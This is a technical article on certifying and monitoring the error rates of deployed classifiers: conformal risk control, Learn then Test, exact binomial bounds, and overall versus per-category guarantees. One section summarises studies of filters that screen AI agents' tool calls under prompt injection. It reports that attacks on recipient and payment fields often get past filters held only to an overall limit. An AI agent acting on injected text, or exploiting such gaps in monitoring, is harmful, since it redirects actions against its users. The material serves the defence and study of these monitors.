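# One overall error bound or one for each category: certifying and monitoring deployed classifiers

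## Error rates, categories and what a guarantee promises

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels, for example a customer's message to the department that should deal with it. An organisation that deploys a classifier usually wants to promise a limit on its error rate. The limit can apply to the average over all inputs or to each category of input separately, where a category might be a kind of request, a type of harm, or the role that a field plays on a form. Statistical methods, several of them only a few years old, can back either promise with a proof, given a set of labelled examples and some assumptions about where future inputs come from. A proven statement that an error rate is at most some limit is called a certificate.

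Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, faced this choice in a study of cached answers for AI agents. People give a voice assistant the same few commands dozens of times a week, and sending each one to a large language model costs between one and five cents. A small classifier can instead guess the intent behind the command (turn off the lights, check the calendar) and serve a stored response for that intent. When it guesses wrong, the agent does the wrong thing without warning. Basu could certify the overall rate of such mistakes but rarely the rate for a single intent, and advised deployments with 10 to 20 intents to certify the overall rate and monitor each intent's errors "without formal guarantees". Whether that is good enough depends first on what the overall certificate guarantees, which is not obvious, partly because people compute "the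 error rate" in at least four ways.

### Thresholds and calibration

Along with its label, a classifier returns a confidence score between 0 and 1, typically the largest of the probabilities it gives to the possible labels. The operator fixes a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the classifier acts by itself and the input counts as accepted. Otherwise the classifier defers, to a person or to a slower and more expensive model. The fraction of inputs it accepts is the acceptance rate. (Many papers call this "coverage". That invites confusion, since in the closely related work on prediction sets, where a model returns several candidate labels at once, coverage means the chance that the set contains the true one.)

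A score of 0.97 does not necessarily mean that 97 percent of answers with that score are right, so the operator has to set the threshold using a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used in training. The obvious procedure is to try many thresholds on this set and keep the lowest one whose observed error rate is within the limit. *Risk Control*, a documentation page for the open-source Python library MAPIE, warns that meeting the target on such data guarantees nothing about new data.

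Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured how often the obvious procedure misses its target. They treated 2,000 short commands to a voice assistant as the whole population, drew 10,000 calibration samples of 1,000 from it, and checked the threshold chosen from each sample against all 2,000 commands. Wherever the target was demanding enough to matter, the threshold missed it in 39 to 53 percent of the draws. One should expect a miss rate of about half, because the procedure stops where the estimate just meets the limit, and the true value is then roughly as likely to be on one side of the limit as the other.

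A proven guarantee sets an error limit $\alpha$, the highest error rate the organisation promises to allow. Some guarantees also have a failure probability $\delta$, the chance that the calibration sample was misleading and the error rate exceeds $\alpha$. All of them assume that the calibration inputs resemble the deployment inputs. This assumption is usually exchangeability, which means that shuffling the two sets of inputs together would not change their joint distribution. Some proofs need the stronger condition that the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution (i.i.d.).

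The independence assumption can easily fail. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) had a language model extract 13,859 fields from 800 receipts and found that errors clustered by receipt, so the fields provided about half as much evidence as the same number of independent fields would. A certificate that treated the fields as independent accepted 17 percent of them. One that treated whole receipts as the independent units, and bounded a slightly different quantity, the average error rate per receipt, accepted 6 percent.

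For a worked example, take a filter that sorts messages into ten categories, with shares of 40, 20, 12, 8, 6, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1 percent of the traffic, under an overall error limit of 2 percent. Write $p_k$ for the share of category $k$, and $r_k$ for its per-category error rate, the fraction of messages truly in $k$ that the filter accepts and gets wrong. The overall error rate is the average of these, weighted by share:

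$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{10} p_k\, r_k .$$

So the largest category weighs forty times as much in $R$ as the smallest.

### On average, or with high probability

Conformal risk control, the method of Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gives a promise that holds on average. Let $L_i(\tau)$ be 1 if the classifier, at threshold $\tau$, accepts calibration input $i$ and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. Let $\hat R(\tau)$ be the average of these over the $n$ calibration inputs. The method takes the lowest threshold $\hat\tau$ for which

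$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha ,$$

and guarantees that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\tau)\big] \le \alpha .$$

The extra $1/(n+1)$ counts the next input as an error before it is seen. Because the inputs are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss cannot exceed their average. With 1,000 calibration messages and a limit of 2 percent, the filter may use the lowest threshold at which it makes at most 19 errors on them.

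The expectation averages over both the calibration sample and the next input, but an organisation draws one calibration sample and then uses the resulting threshold for months. The error rate at that threshold can differ from the average. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows that, for prediction sets with a fixed calibration set, coverage follows a Beta distribution. With 1,000 examples and a 90 percent target, it is typically between 88 and 92 percent. The same calculation applies to the filter, provided that its confidence scores have no ties and that it would break the limit if it accepted everything. Its true error rate then follows a Beta(20, 981) distribution. The rate is between about 1.3 and 2.8 percent for nine calibration samples in ten, and above 2 percent for 47 percent of samples.

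Gurram found much the same on the receipts. With a limit of 10 percent, an on-average rule averaged 9.6 percent over 40 random splits of the data, as guaranteed, but exceeded 10 percent in 19 of them.

The stronger promise is

$$\mathbb{P}\big(R(\hat\tau) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta ,$$

where $R(\hat\tau)$ is the true error rate at the chosen threshold and the probability is over the draw of the calibration set alone. Two methods deliver it. Risk-controlling prediction sets, from Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, put an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold and take the lowest threshold from which the bound stays under $\alpha$ all the way up. (Bates and colleagues designed this for prediction sets, where a larger set makes fewer mistakes. For a classifier that can defer, a higher threshold plays the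 same part.) The simplest bound, Hoeffding's, adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ to the observed rate. With 1,000 examples and $\delta$ at 5 percent that is 3.9 percentage points, so it could never certify a 2 percent limit, even for a filter that made no errors at all. For outcomes that are simply right or wrong, Bates and colleagues advise always using the exact binomial bound instead. With that bound the filter passes if it makes at most 12 errors in 1,000, compared with 19 under the on-average rule.

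Learn then Test, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turns the search for a threshold into a series of hypothesis tests:

1. For each candidate threshold, state the null hypothesis that the true error rate there is above $\alpha$.
2. Compute a p-value: the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly $\alpha$.
3. Start at the highest threshold and work downwards for as long as the p-value is at most $\delta$. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

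This version needs no correction for trying many thresholds, because it can certify a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first bad one in the order, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. The operator must fix the order before looking at the calibration data. For the filter, the answer is again 12 errors. According to MAPIE, both high-probability methods assume i.i.d. data, whereas conformal risk control needs only exchangeability.

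In the experiments, the stronger guarantee mostly works as intended, but it greatly reduces automation. Learn then Test missed its target in at most 3.2 percent of Brom and Weigang's draws. For one commercial model, on Portuguese commands with a 99 percent accuracy target, it accepted 338 commands in 1,000, while the obvious procedure accepted 848. On Gurram's receipts, a Learn then Test certificate with $\delta$ at 10 percent exceeded the limit in one of 40 splits. It accepted 17 percent of the fields, while the on-average rule accepted 32 percent. The on-average rule also used a better confidence score, so the guarantee doesn't account for the whole gap.

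The on-average promise is hard to defend for an organisation that calibrates once and then quotes a limit to somebody else, because that limit is about as likely as not to be false. The high-probability promise is closer to what the listener will take the limit to mean. But at $\delta$ of 5 percent, up to one calibration sample in twenty still yields a threshold that breaks the limit. The formula doesn't bound the size of the excess, and the organisation cannot tell from the calibration data whether its own sample is one of these. There may also be no threshold that qualifies, in which case the classifier has to defer everything. And because $R$ is still the overall error rate, neither promise sets a limit for any single category.

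### Four denominators

Suppose the filter receives 1,000 messages, accepts 900 of them and gets 18 of those wrong. Fifty of the messages truly belong to category A. The filter accepts all 50 and gives 10 of them some other label. It assigns 45 messages to A, namely the 40 it got right and 5 that belong elsewhere. (The remaining 3 errors have nothing to do with A.)

| Error rate among | Inputs | Errors | Rate |
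|---|---|---|---|
| all inputs | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| accepted inputs | 900 | 18 | 2.0% |
| inputs truly in category A | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| inputs assigned to category A | 45 | 5 | 11% |

All four are in use. Basu divides by all inputs, so the certificate limits the chance that a random query is both accepted and wrong. *Learn then Test* divides by accepted inputs in its treatment of classifiers that may abstain. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) does the same, applying the method to fields on invoices and order forms and sending whatever falls below the threshold to human review.

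This makes little difference when 900 of 1,000 inputs are accepted, but a great deal when few are, because the error rate among accepted inputs is the share of all inputs that are accepted and wrong, divided by the acceptance rate. On the harder of Basu's two real data sets, with 20 intents and a limit of 20 percent, the classifier accepted 26.0 percent of the test queries, and 4.8 percent of all test queries were accepted and wrong. So 18 percent of the answers served were wrong, and at that acceptance rate the certificate would have allowed 77 percent.

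The choice of denominator also determines which methods are valid. Conformal risk control and risk-controlling prediction sets both need an error measure that never increases as the threshold rises. The error rate among all inputs meets this requirement, but the rate among accepted inputs may not. For example, if raising the filter's threshold makes it defer 100 more messages that it would have classified correctly, the error rate among accepted messages rises from 2.0 to 2.25 percent, while the rate among all messages stays at 1.8 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that conformal risk control can then exceed its limit by almost any amount. Learn then Test doesn't have this requirement, which is one reason it is used so often in work on accepted inputs.

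The two category rates in the table count errors that affect different people. If A is fraud, the filter took 20 percent of the fraud for something else, and 11 percent of the mail it labeled as fraud was innocent. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) uses the "assigned" version. It sets a threshold for each kind of medical entity to limit the share of wrong extractions among those it accepts as that kind. Its formula compares the raw observed rate with the limit and makes no allowance for sampling error, so it looks more like the obvious procedure that Brom and Weigang tested than like a certificate. The per-category rate $r_k$ is the "truly in" version, the one that adds up to $R$ in the formula above.

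### Which categories the operator can see

If some categories are harder than others, the operator may be able to give each its own threshold, depending on what the operator knows when an input arrives.

Some categories are known before the classifier runs, such as whether a field on a form is the date or the total, or, usually, what language a message is in. For these, the operator can split the calibration set by category, run any of the methods above on each part, and apply the matching threshold to each new input. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the equivalent for prediction sets, using the example of a medical classifier that should work equally well for every ethnic group. Gurram applies the approach to receipts, grouping fields by type or by how well the extracted value matches text on the page.

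When the categories are the true labels, such as fraud, one can measure each category's error rate on the labeled calibration examples. But a new message's true label is unknown at run time, so the filter cannot use it to look up a threshold.

The operator can set a threshold for each label that the classifier assigns, as Brom and Weigang describe. These thresholds control errors among inputs *assigned* to a category, but do much less to control errors among inputs that truly belong to it. In the table, the ten A messages that the filter got wrong all received other labels and passed the thresholds for those labels, so raising A's threshold would not have stopped any of them.

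Prediction sets offer a way round. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) states the goal as

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y \in C(X) \mid Y = y\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every label } y,$$

where $C(X)$ is the set of labels predicted for input $X$ and $Y$ is the true one. The trick, which *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes briefly, is to test every candidate label against that label's own threshold and keep all those that pass. Whatever the true label is, it has then faced the right threshold. The catch is that the output is a set. Even ordinary prediction sets, without the condition on each label, averaged 1.67 intents per query on Basu's easier data set at a 10 percent limit, and an assistant that must either turn off the lights or not has no use for one and two-thirds intents.

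A classifier that must give a single answer can still be certified for each true category. *Learn then Test* allows several limits at once. It computes a p-value for each category at a given threshold and accepts the threshold only if the largest p-value is at most $\delta$. The filter then applies one threshold to all messages, so it does not need to know a message's true category, and the certificate covers all ten values of $r_k$. The true categories are needed only for calibration, so the calibration set must contain enough labelled examples of each, including the one that makes up 1 percent of the traffic.

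## What one overall bound says about each category

Without enough labelled examples of a rare category, an organisation can still deduce something about it from the overall certificate. The overall error rate $R$ is a sum of terms $p_k r_k$, and none of them can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total:

$$p_k\, r_k \le R \le \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_k \le \frac{\alpha}{p_k}.$$

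$R$ alone gives no tighter bound, because all the errors may fall in one category. In that case $p_k r_k = R$, and the category's error rate equals the bound. The table below shows the bounds for the ten-category filter with its overall limit of 2 percent. The right-hand column shows the reverse calculation, which is explained after the table.

| Share of traffic | Highest error rate that a 2% overall limit allows | Overall limit needed to guarantee 2% in this category |
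|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 0.80% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.40% |
| 12% | 17% | 0.24% |
| 8% | 25% | 0.16% |
| 6% | 33% | 0.12% |
| 5% | 40% | 0.10% |
| 4% | 50% | 0.08% |
| 2% (two categories) | 100% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 100% | 0.02% |

Out of 10,000 messages, the limit allows 200 errors. The 4 percent category contributes 400 of those messages, so if all the errors fall there, the filter gets half of the category wrong and still stays within the limit. Each of the three smallest categories contributes 200 messages or fewer. The filter could get every message in any one of them wrong without exceeding the limit, so the overall bound doesn't guarantee any accuracy for these categories.

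All ten bounds follow from $R \le \alpha$, so they hold at once without a correction for there being ten of them. If the certificate has a failure probability of 5 percent, so does the whole column. But errors in every category count toward the same $\alpha$, so the worst cases cannot all happen together. For example, if one of the 2 percent categories fails completely, the other nine must be free of errors.

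A milder failure can affect many more categories. Suppose the filter makes no errors in the largest category and errs on 3.3 percent of the messages in each of the others. The overall rate is then just under 2 percent, but nine of the ten categories are above 2 percent. The certificate guarantees only that at least one category is within the limit.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 percent of patients but for none under 25. By the arithmetic above, this can happen whenever patients under 25 make up 5 percent of the practice or less.

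The limits of an overall bound matter more because errors seem to fall more heavily on rare categories. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) gives the same share-weighted sum for prediction sets, and cites two recent studies in which standard methods covered common classes more often than promised and rare classes less often.

### Protecting a category through the overall rate

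If the organisation can set only the overall limit, it must set it at $\alpha p_k$ to ensure that $r_k \le \alpha$ for category $k$. The right-hand column of the table shows these limits. To protect all ten categories, the organisation must use the smallest, 0.02 percent, or two errors in 10,000 messages.

Under the on-average rule, this takes at least 4,999 calibration messages and a threshold at which the filter gets none of them wrong. About 50 of those messages would belong to the smallest category. If the organisation assessed these 50 separately, a threshold with no errors among them would be enough to meet a 2 percent limit for that category. So for the smallest category, using the overall bound takes no more data than bounding the category directly. But it leaves the filter handling fewer messages automatically, because the threshold has to avoid errors on all 5,000 messages instead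 of on 50.

Barber and colleagues studied intervals that predict a number, such as a patient's fall in blood pressure. Intervals with 99.5 percent overall coverage have at least 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, but they are generally much wider than intervals with 95 percent overall coverage. Barber and colleagues proved that if the guarantee must hold for every group of that size, including groups that nobody has named, essentially no method can produce shorter intervals, at least when the inputs vary continuously. Fixing the groups in advance and calibrating for each one avoids this limit.

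Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, asked what happens when the groups have names but the method ignores them. They study AI agents, which act by issuing tool calls. These are structured commands, such as "send email", with separate fields for the recipient, the body and the attachments. Each field has a role. A recipient or a payment account is a "target" because it determines where the action goes, while the body of an email is "content". These roles are the categories, and the operator knows them before the safety filter runs. An error, which they call a violation, occurs when untrusted text has changed a field's value against the user's wishes and the filter allows it.

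The proof compares two situations that look the same to anyone who records only overall losses. In both, every call has ten fields, one of which is a target, so targets make up 10 percent of fields. One call in five is bad, meaning that untrusted text has changed exactly one of its fields. The detector's scores have the same distribution for bad calls as for good ones. The only difference is that the changed field is always content in the first situation and always the target in the second.

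Now let a filter allow half of the bad calls. One call in ten then goes through with one bad field out of ten, so the overall error rate is 1 percent in both situations. Among targets, the error rate is zero in the first and 10 percent in the second. In general, if each call has $m$ fields of which $a$ have the role in question, a fraction $b$ of calls are bad, and the filter allows a fraction $q$ of those, then in the second situation

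$$R = \frac{bq}{m}, \qquad r_k = \frac{bq}{a} = \frac{m}{a}\,R = \frac{R}{p_k}.$$

The calibration data contain only the scores and average loss of each call, and these have the same distribution in both situations, so the filter must behave identically in both. To guarantee $\alpha$ for targets in the second situation, it must keep the overall rate at or below $\alpha p_k$. It then blocks just as many harmless calls in the first situation, where nobody ever touches a target. Rahman and colleagues call this the "price of coarseness".

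Recording the role of each changed field is enough to tell the two situations apart. The proof depends on what information the calibration data include, not on how many thresholds the filter has. Rahman and colleagues say that every single-threshold defence incurs the penalty, which seems too broad. The version of Learn then Test described earlier uses one threshold for everything, but it checks each category's errors when choosing that threshold, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

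### Tests on recorded tool calls

To measure the effect in practice, Rahman and colleagues recorded agents under attack on two benchmarks. AgentDojo covers banking, office work, Slack and travel, and InjecAgent is another collection of attacks on agents that use tools. The agents were built on six models released in 2024 or 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Attacks will succeed at different rates on current models, but the arithmetic stays the same.

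They then replayed the recordings through several filters, mostly across 20 random splits into calibration and test data, without rerunning the models. This makes the filters easy to compare, but it cannot show how an agent would change its plan after a block.

Target fields made up about 12 percent of all fields (between 6 and 21 percent, depending on the model). An overall error limit of 10 percent therefore allows errors in up to 83 percent of target fields. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the filter with that overall limit left violations in 10.5 percent of target fields, while a filter with a separate 1 percent limit for target fields left none.

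The 10.5 percent is the highest figure for any of the six models, and it comes from a single split. Over 20 splits, GPT-4o averaged 5.0 percent, and the other models averaged as low as 1.1 percent. All of these figures exceed the 1 percent that Rahman and colleagues wanted for targets, but they are far below 83 percent, so the errors were much less concentrated in target fields than the bound permits. The comparison is also uneven, because the overall limit was ten times as loose as the limit for targets. To guarantee 1 percent for targets, the overall limit would have had to be 0.12 percent.

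On InjecAgent, with GPT-4o-mini and the same 10 percent overall limit, only 2.9 percent of all fields were in violation, yet every attacked target field got through. Presumably the attacks touched so few fields that the filter could stay well under the limit without blocking anything.

The same dilution can happen inside a category. The error rate for targets counts clean target fields as well as attacked ones. This made little difference in the AgentDojo recordings, where 85 to 94 percent of target fields were under attack, but attacks would be much rarer in ordinary use. If one target field in a hundred were under attack, a filter could let every attack through and still meet a 1 percent limit for targets. Rahman and colleagues suggest calibrating on attacked fields alone when the error rate on those fields is what matters.

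### Changing the weights

A natural repair keeps one threshold and one limit but changes the average. Rahman and colleagues tried three versions. The first counts errors in dangerous roles more heavily, the second weights each error by the inverse of its role's share, and the third judges a call by its maximum risk instead of its mean risk. They measured usefulness as the fraction of tasks the agent completes when the filter rejects the calls it flags.

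None of the three held target violations to 1 percent on all six models. One left violations in 21.2 percent of target fields on its worst model. The other two left violations in at most 3.2 percent, but usefulness fell as low as 14.7 percent of tasks with one and 0.4 percent with the other. With the plain average, usefulness was between 23.6 and 34.3 percent.

The filter with a separate threshold for each role kept target violations between 0.0 and 0.3 percent, while the agents completed between 9.4 and 14.9 percent of tasks. Only this filter met the target limit throughout, and doing so probably reduced usefulness by more than half on most models. The filters may again not have been held to equally strict limits, since the violation figures for the plain average match those Rahman and colleagues report elsewhere for a 10 percent overall limit.

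These results come from a detector score that had access to the attacker's text, which no real deployment would have. The averages below, taken over six models, use a score that an operator could compute. "Attacks that succeed" means the fraction of attacked runs in which at least one high-risk field gets through.

| Filter | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed, rejecting flagged calls | Tasks completed, restoring flagged fields |
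|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| One overall limit | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% |
| A limit for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

The last column is for a filter that replaces a flagged value with a trusted one instead of rejecting the whole call. It shows that much of the loss in completed tasks depends on what happens after a field is flagged. Even so, the overall limit stopped most attacks with almost no loss of completed tasks, while stopping the remaining 6 percent meant losing many more.

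Reweighting the categories also cannot make the overall bound tight enough for every category. If category $k$ has weight $w_k$, and the weights add up to one, then a limit of $\alpha$ on the weighted average gives $r_k \le \alpha / w_k$. Raising the weight of a rare category tightens its bound but loosens at least one other category's. Equal weights make the largest of these bounds as small as possible, and for the filter they give a bound of 20 percent in each of the ten categories. This is an improvement for the smallest categories, which had no bound at all, but the largest category's bound rises from 5 percent to 20 percent, and every category's bound is still ten times the limit that the organisation wanted.

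Bhattacharyya and colleagues show how to guarantee such an equally weighted average for prediction sets. Their method tightens the limit by an amount that depends on the category with the most weight per calibration example. If we apply their method to the filter, with 1,000 calibration messages and ten of them from the smallest category, the correction is that category's weight divided by its number of messages, $0.1/10$, or one percentage point. That leaves half of the 2 percent limit for the filter's errors.

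### When gains can cancel errors

The bound $\alpha/p_k$ requires nonnegative losses. Some certificates limit a difference in performance, which can be negative, so even the weak guarantee in the table does not hold for them.

*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that receive worked examples from a user, some of them wrong. The loss is 1 if the examples turn a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if they do the reverse, and 0 if they make no difference. To limit the harm, the model answers from an intermediate layer as soon as its confidence there passes a threshold. If its confidence never passes the threshold, the model ignores the examples. Wynn and colleagues used Learn then Test to choose a single threshold on an equal mix of correct and incorrect examples.

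Across eight classification tasks and four versions of the Llama model, the average loss always stayed within the limit, but the loss on inputs with incorrect examples could exceed it. This can happen because gains on inputs with correct examples offset those losses in the average. If half the inputs have correct examples, half have incorrect ones, and the limit is 5 percentage points, a gain of 20 points on the first half allows a loss of 30 points on the second.

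Counting every gain as zero makes the losses non-negative again, so the usual bound applies. With an equal mix of correct and incorrect examples, the loss from incorrect examples can be at most twice the limit. Wynn and colleagues found that it could still exceed the limit. Counting gains as zero is also more cautious. At a limit of 5 percent, the version that keeps the gains ran 53 percent fewer layers on average. Wynn and colleagues would have liked to calibrate separately for correct and incorrect examples, but whether a user's examples are correct isn't known in advance, just as a message's true category isn't known when it is filtered.

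### What the overall bound does establish

An overall certificate limits the total number of errors. Under the on-average guarantee of Angelopoulos and colleagues, each new input has an expected loss of at most $\alpha$. Expectations add whether or not the errors are independent, so the expected number of errors in $N$ new inputs is at most $\alpha N$. For the filter, that is at most 200 errors in 10,000 messages, averaged over the calibration samples the organisation might have drawn. With a high-probability certificate, the expected total for the threshold in use is at most 200, unless the calibration sample was misleading.

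An organisation may need only this overall figure to staff a complaints desk or set aside money for refunds of roughly equal size. The figure assumes that the mix of categories stays the same as in the calibration set. If a category with a high error rate makes up a larger share after launch, the total can rise above 200 even if the filter's error rate in each category hasn't changed.

The on-average rule also uses almost all of this allowance. It selects the lowest threshold that qualifies, and under the Beta distribution given earlier, the filter's error rate has a mean of almost exactly 2 percent.

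Improving the filter on the largest category can therefore raise the error rates in the smaller ones. Suppose that retraining makes the filter better at the largest category and changes nothing else. The overall error rate falls further below the limit, so recalibration lowers the threshold for every category. The filter then accepts more messages, the overall rate returns to just under 2 percent, and the error rates in the other nine categories stay the same or rise.

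## How many labelled examples a bound for each category takes

With a separate bound for each category, the filter has to meet each bound on that category's own examples, so gains in one category can no longer offset errors in another. The main drawback is having to label enough examples in each category, and the number needed depends heavily on which inequality the organisation uses to compute the bound.

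### Hoeffding's bound and the exact bound

Suppose the calibration set has $n_k$ independent examples that truly belong to category $k$, and that at a given threshold the filter makes no errors on them. The observed error rate is zero, so the upper confidence bound consists entirely of the allowance for sampling error. Under Hoeffding's inequality that allowance is $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n_k}$, which is at most $\alpha$ only if

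$$n_k \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\alpha^2}.$$

With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 10 percent, this comes to 116 examples.

The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, uses a more direct calculation. If the true error rate in the category were above $\alpha$, the filter would get through each example without an error with probability below $1-\alpha$, and through all of them with probability below $(1-\alpha)^{n_k}$. The filter passes if that number is at most $\delta$, so

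$$n_k \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

For the same $\alpha$ and $\delta$ this gives 22 examples instead of 116. If the filter makes $x$ errors, it passes when the probability of seeing $x$ or fewer, at a true rate of exactly $\alpha$, is at most $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{x} \binom{n_k}{j}\, \alpha^j (1-\alpha)^{n_k-j} \le \delta .$$

One error raises the requirement from 22 to 38.

The gap between the two bounds widens as the limit gets stricter. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) derives the same two formulas and notes that the exact bound needs only about $2\alpha$ times as many examples as Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so it must allow for losses that vary as much as coin flips. Errors that happen 2 percent of the time vary much less, and the binomial formula uses this.

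| Error limit α | Failure probability δ | Hoeffding, no errors | Exact, no errors | Exact, one error | Exact, two errors | Exact, no errors, δ split over ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 116 | 22 | 38 | 52 | 44 |
| 10% | 5% | 150 | 29 | 46 | 61 | 51 |
| 5% | 5% | 600 | 59 | 93 | 124 | 104 |
| 2% | 5% | 3,745 | 149 | 236 | 313 | 263 |
| 1% | 5% | 14,979 | 299 | 473 | 628 | 528 |

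At a failure probability of 5 percent, the exact bound needs about $3/\alpha$ error-free examples.

These counts include the examples that the filter defers, because $r_k$ is a fraction of the whole category. For the error rate among accepted inputs, only accepted examples count, so if the filter accepts half of a category, it takes about 298 examples to get 149 accepted ones.

An organisation should plan to label more examples than the no-errors column lists. If the filter's true error rate in a category is 1 percent, half the limit, it will make no errors on 149 examples only 22 percent of the time. With 1,000 examples, of which it may get 12 wrong, it will pass about 79 percent of the time. An operator who can raise the threshold will usually find one that passes, but the filter will then defer more messages. With 149 examples, the lowest threshold at which the filter makes no errors has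 a true error rate of about 0.7 percent on average, roughly a third of the 2 percent allowed. With 1,000 examples and up to 12 errors allowed, the average is about 1.3 percent.

### Searching for a threshold

The table's figures are for an operator who tests thresholds from the highest down, as Learn then Test allows, and so uses the full $\delta$ for each test. Zhou and Wang instead divide $\delta$ by the number of candidate thresholds. With 200 calibration examples and $\delta$ at 10 percent, the exact bound then needs 73 accepted, error-free examples for a 10 percent limit, compared with 22 in the table. Hoeffding's bound needs about 380, more than the whole calibration set, so it cannot certify any threshold at that limit, even for a perfect detector.

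Zhou and Wang bound the error rate among accepted inputs, and the highest threshold accepts very few. A sequence of tests that starts there fails the first one for lack of data and stops. So the operator has to start at a lower threshold that is likely to accept enough examples, or correct for the search.

When the denominator is instead the whole category, a threshold that accepts nothing makes no errors, so at a 2 percent limit it passes as soon as the category has 149 examples. The resulting certificate is true but useless, so a certificate for $r_k$ means little without the category's acceptance rate. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which bounds errors among the images a classifier accepts, sensibly considers only thresholds that accept at least 20 calibration examples. If none of them passes, it returns "not certified" and reports the error rate as undefined rather than zero.

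### Joint and separate claims

A failure probability of 5 percent applies to one certificate. If an organisation issues ten, one for each category, up to 0.5 of them will be false on average. The chance that at least one is false can be as high as 50 percent, or 40 percent if the ten calibration samples are independent. For this reason, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, object to the common practice of calibrating each group separately and treating the results as one guarantee.

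The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of claims. For the ten-category filter, each certificate then has a failure probability of 0.5 percent, and the chance that any of them is false is at most 5 percent, whether or not the samples are independent. The requirement for a 2 percent limit rises from 149 examples per category to 263. This requirement depends on $\delta$ only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as categories are added. A joint claim over 100 categories takes 377 examples in each.

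Separate claims suffice when people use each certificate by itself. A team that relies only on the fraud certificate was promised a 5 percent failure probability for that certificate, and an error in the invoice certificate doesn't affect them. A contract that says every category's error rate is below 2 percent needs a joint claim, because one false certificate makes the whole statement false.

It is also necessary when the organisation publishes only the certificates that passed. If 100 categories all have error rates slightly above the limit, up to five can be expected to pass by luck, and every published certificate will be false. With $\delta$ split 100 ways, the chance of publishing any false certificate is at most 5 percent.

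A joint claim does not require splitting $\delta$ among the ten categories if they all share one threshold. Learn then Test accepts a shared threshold only when every category passes. The certificate can be false only if the first bad threshold in the sequence passes, which requires a category that is over its limit to pass its own test. The probability of this is at most $\delta$, so 149 examples in each category are enough. Each category needs 263 examples when it has its own threshold, or when the organisation wants to certify the categories that pass and leave out the rest.

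The drawback of the shared threshold is that the hardest category sets it for all the others, and a single category with 148 examples blocks the certificate for all ten. In simulations, Zhou and Wang calibrated a threshold for each of three groups and applied the strictest to everything. At a 10 percent limit, acceptance fell from 62 percent to 2 percent. They tested on three other groups and corrected for the threshold search, so this drop is probably near the worst an operator should expect.

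### Guarantees that hold on average

The on-average rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues asks for less. Applied to one category, it adds $1/(n_k+1)$ to the scaled error rate, so even with no errors it can meet the limit only if

$$\frac{1}{n_k+1} \le \alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n_k \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}-1 .$$

That is 49 examples for a 2 percent limit and nine for a 10 percent limit. With fewer examples, the method falls back on its strictest setting and the filter defers everything. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* derives the same minimum for prediction sets, where a label with too few examples has an infinite threshold and therefore appears in every set. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) also uses this minimum.

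No correction is needed for several categories, because each guarantee is about that category's own average, and ten such guarantees can all be true at once. But they do not show how many categories exceed the limit with the calibration sample the organisation actually drew. With 49 examples and a threshold set to make no errors on them, the category's true error rate is above 2 percent for 37 percent of samples and above 4 percent for 14 percent, provided that the filter would exceed 4 percent if it accepted the whole category.

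*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* gives an example with even less data. With ten examples of a class and a target of 90 percent coverage, the true coverage has about an 11 percent chance of being below 80 percent. Across hundreds of classes, dozens could have coverage that low, even though the guarantee holds for each. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) gives the same warning about classes with few calibration examples.

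At this limit, the on-average rule needs 49 labelled examples, a third as many as the exact bound, only because its guarantee is weaker.

### Basu's comparison of nine bounds

The formulas give minimum sample sizes, but not how much traffic a classifier can handle once it has the data. In March 2026, Basu compared nine bounds by this measure, using the voice-assistant setting described earlier. On the two real data sets, the classifier was SetFit, a small language model with 22 million parameters, trained on eight examples of each intent.

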